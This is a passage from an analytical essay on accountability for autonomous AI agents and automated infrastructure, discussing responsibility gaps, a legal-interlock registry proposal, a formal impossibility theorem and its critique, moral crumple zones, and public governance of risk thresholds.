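Peter Königs questions whether responsibility gaps are a real problem, and Daniel Tigard denies that AI creates one. Tigard emphasizes forward-looking responsibility, which means correcting what went wrong and preventing it from happening again. They have a point, because when lightning starts a fire, people accept that nobody is to blame but still expect someone to repair the damage and install better protection.

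Unlike lightning, an automatic system is a product, and a company that can avoid blame by using an unpredictable one has a reason to choose it, even if a more predictable system would do the job. An accountability gap that someone can create deliberately and profit from is more troubling than one that arises by bad luck.

### Writing the judgment in advance

If responsibility depends on who set an agent's limits, somebody has to keep a record of it. Blycha and colleagues propose to do this with the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA. It would work roughly as follows:

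1. An independent registry lists each AI agent and links it to a person or company that is legally responsible for it.
2. The responsible person approves contracts and policies, partly written as code, that define what the agent may do.
3. Before each act that these documents cover, a mechanism called the legal interlock compares the proposed act with them.
4. The interlock allows the act, denies it, forwards it or escalates it to the responsible person.
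5. A log connects each verdict to that person.

Blycha and colleagues call this "judgment written in advance". They compare it to setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares. A trade within those prices is attributable to the person who set them, even if that person was asleep at the time.

Suppose a hospital's agent may spend up to $10,000 an order with any approved supplier. An order for $9,000 goes through immediately, and one for $12,000 waits for the responsible person's approval. If the agent places fifty unnecessary orders for $9,000 each, the hospital can see who set the $10,000 limit and who forgot to cap total spending.

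An ordinary access setting can restrict an agent just as tightly, but it doesn't show whether the person who granted access had the legal authority to do so. AULA is also meant to work between companies. Each company's interlock would check a deal independently and could refuse unregistered agents. Software could learn from the responsible person's past decisions and begin to apply them. It could restrict the agent further, but only a person could give the agent more freedom.

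Blycha and colleagues acknowledge several limits:

- A rule can omit something important. A cap on value and a list of approved customers would both let an agent mislead those customers about prices.
- AULA can restrict an agent that escalates too many decisions, but it can't make the responsible person think carefully about them.
- The safeguards help less if they tend to fail in the same situations.
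- Anyone can copy an openly available model onto their own computer and run it unregistered. Registered agents can refuse to deal with it, but the registry can't stop it from running.

They have not yet measured how much the safeguards would help, and intend to use simulations to find out.

AULA would mainly address the complaint that the people who set boundaries are hard to identify. It wouldn't show that they had chosen well, and a name in a registry can become a formality, as the certificate signed by Knight Capital's chief executive did. Recording a tired employee as the approver of a bad decision might also make it easier to blame the wrong person.

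### Too many hands

Knowing everyone who contributed doesn't settle who should answer for the combined result. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes three situations: one organization governs all the agents, several organizations share an agreed set of rules, or agents meet on the open internet with nobody in charge. A single company can do less to prevent harm in each successive situation, and some risks are no existing organization's responsibility.

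Tibebu and Shemtaga make a stronger claim. They say they have proved that, when AI agents are autonomous enough, no way of dividing responsibility among individual participants can be legitimate. Their theorem is about groups in which people and AI agents respond to each other in a loop, such as traders who react to a program that reacts to them. It rests on four axioms:

- **Attributability:** only participants who affected the outcome can share responsibility for it.
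- **Foreseeability:** a participant's share can't exceed the probability that they could have given to the outcome when they acted.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one participant's share must exceed some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem scores each AI agent by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability that it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. The other measures how little the supervisor's beliefs reveal about the agent's. Let Λ (lambda) be the lowest score among the AI agents in the loop, and n the number of participants, human and artificial, in the smallest such loop. The proof has three main steps:

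1. Nobody in the loop can foresee certain of its outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ.
2. By the foreseeability axiom, nobody's share can exceed 1 − Λ, so all the shares together can't exceed n(1 − Λ).
3. The shares must add up to 1, which is impossible if n(1 − Λ) is less than 1.

Accountability therefore fails when:

Λ > 1 − 1/n

Tibebu and Shemtaga call this threshold the Accountability Horizon. With three participants it is about 0.667. In their example of a trading firm, Λ is 0.621, so the shares can total up to 3 × 0.379, or about 1.14, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If the programs became more independent and Λ rose to 0.7, the shares could total only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility would belong to nobody. Audits or an oversight board wouldn't help unless they also made the programs less autonomous.

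They checked the formulas on 3,000 computer-generated systems and acknowledge that this shows the theory is consistent with itself, not that it describes real organizations.

### Whether the axioms fit infrastructure

The foreseeability axiom fits infrastructure badly because most serious accidents there are unlikely. In ordinary life, people can be fully responsible for an unlikely harm they should have guarded against. Suppose an engineer working alone accepts a 1% chance that a setting will black out a city, and it does. The axiom limits the engineer's share of responsibility to 1%, while completeness requires the shares to total 100%, so the axioms conflict even with no AI and no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that a legitimate division always exists below their threshold, but their proof assumes that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1, which they usually don't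 for a rare accident.

The theorem also doesn't account well for the people who set boundaries. Limits chosen outside the loop affect what happens inside it, but the proof concentrates on outcomes that nobody outside the loop affects, so an engineer who limited the agents beforehand would have no share of the responsibility. Completeness also allows part of the responsibility to go to AI agents, which can't pay damages or explain why anyone chose those limits, so a division could satisfy every axiom and still leave people answering for very little.

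The theorem doesn't capture the usual worry about too many hands either. Its threshold rises with the number of participants, reaching 0.9 for a loop of ten, so involving more people makes a complete division easier. The theorem also has little bearing on conventional equipment. Engineers can predict what a relay will do from its setting, so the relay's score is near zero. In the last seconds of the Iberian blackout, machines were reacting to other machines, with no people in the loop.

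Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest avoiding the impossibility by holding groups responsible together. It disappears if having affected the outcome is enough to make the group responsible. Courts and regulators already do something similar when they hold a company liable without first dividing responsibility among its staff. This is harder when the group consists of several companies, unless one of them answers for the combination, as a grid operator could.

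### The people left beside the system

Madeleine Clare Elish compares some operators of automatic systems to the crumple zone of a car, which collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. In what she calls a "moral crumple zone," the nearest person takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

The accidents at Three Mile Island and with the Tempe test car count more against supervision than against boundaries. In both, operators were supposed to supervise a machine whose design made that difficult, and they failed. If a company doesn't pretend that an operator is supervising each action, it has no such operator to blame.

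Boundaries still leave some people exposed to blame, such as the technician who types in a setting that someone else chose, or the engineer on call when an alarm sounds. Medsker and Virmani argue that supposedly autonomous systems often depend on data labelers, content moderators and junior operators on short contracts. Customers don't see this work, but the people who do it can be held liable when something goes wrong.

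A named owner can also become a crumple zone. If a manager insists on a risky limit and registers a junior employee as its owner, that employee will have to defend a choice they didn't make. An owner should at least be senior enough to change the limit, or to switch the system off if the manager won't allow a safer one.

### Harm within the limits

Some harms happen while everyone obeys the rules. Suppose a utility's software is allowed to cut power to any street for up to 20 minutes a day to protect the grid. It repeatedly cuts off the same street because that costs the utility least, and a resident who depends on an electric breathing machine ends up in hospital. The software stayed within its limits, so the resident can't point to a broken rule.

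The resident could still challenge the rule. In American law, following a safety regulation usually doesn't rule out a negligence claim. But the resident would have to show that a careful utility would have chosen a different limit, which may require experts and the utility's records.

Strict liability would make the utility pay without this proof. If the cuts caused 30 injuries a year at $50,000 each, insuring the utility against these claims would have to cost at least $1.5 million a year. The insurer would have a reason to ask why the software kept choosing one street, and the utility would have a reason to change the limit. But if the premiums were cheaper than fixing the problem, the utility might just keep paying them. The resident would get compensation, but no explanation and no protection from the next cut.

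To ask for an explanation, people also have to know that an automatic system caused the harm. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) describe a "reduced-supervision paradox" in *When Agents Act Unwatched*. An AI agent becomes more useful as people watch it less, but accountability then depends more on the permissions, records and checks around it. Someone still has to do the checking, and much of it may fall to users after it is too late to prevent the harm.

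They examined 63 public documents about AI agents, including 46 research papers, and recorded how clearly each one described various functions.

| Function | Clearly described | Partly described | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Checkpoints before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 17 |
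| Independent checking of results | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Undoing or repairing harm | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

The single document that clearly described a way to challenge an action was about designing AI in general, not about a working agent.

Shi and DiFranzo make clear that these figures measure what the public can see, so companies may have such procedures without publishing them. They chose documents rich in technical detail, and a research paper on how well an agent navigates websites is unlikely to discuss appeals. One person also did most of the classification, and no second person tested its reliability. Still, someone harmed by an agent would also be limited to public information.

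For this reason, they recommend tracing a single action from the permission behind it through to any later challenge. Suppose a travel agent's AI cancels the wrong passenger's ticket. The company may have a complete log of the commands, while the passenger has no reference number for the cancellation and doesn't know whom to ask. Engineers could use the log to find the fault, but the log doesn't by itself make the company answerable to the passenger, who also needs someone to look into the cancellation and restore the ticket.

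### Who decides how much harm is acceptable

Even when a limit has a known owner and a good complaints procedure, setting it can involve a choice that one company shouldn't make alone. Suppose a self-driving car brakes hard whenever its software estimates at least a 5% chance that a person is in the way. Raising that threshold to 20% would mean fewer false alarms, so other cars would rear-end it less often, but it would also hit more pedestrians. Engineers can estimate both effects, but they can't calculate how many injuries to drivers should count as much as one injury to a pedestrian.

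When a company sets the threshold privately, the pedestrians have no say in it. Nuclear regulation is more open, since people whose interests a change to an American reactor's license would affect can ask the NRC for a hearing. But an ordinary resident may struggle to challenge a technical calculation, especially if the company keeps part of it secret.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) proposes hybrid institutions, which would combine human judgment with software that can keep up with the systems they oversee. They are meant to avoid both automation that leaves no room for people to intervene and purely human oversight that misses problems at scale. The paper also proposes a "non-delegable core" of public decisions for which a human must remain answerable, even if software becomes better at making them, because the purpose is to keep someone who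 can be called to account.

For the car, such an institution could use software to simulate both thresholds on millions of miles of recorded driving. Officials with a public mandate would then have weeks to choose between them, while the car could still brake in milliseconds. They would publish their reasons and hear objections. Software could keep comparing the predictions with real crashes and report any errors.

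Governments may find this hard to build. Engin and colleagues note that a regulator can have formal authority over a system without the technical ability to check it, and that companies often have more of the necessary expertise. The officials in this example would depend on the manufacturer's crash data and might have to accept its account of how the software works. They would need a legal right to the data and staff who could run the simulations themselves.

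Regulators couldn't hold hearings on every setting in every car or substation, because they would soon have too many to review, as people who supervise single decisions do. They could instead decide how much risk a class of systems may impose on outsiders, and require each company to show how its settings stay within that limit.
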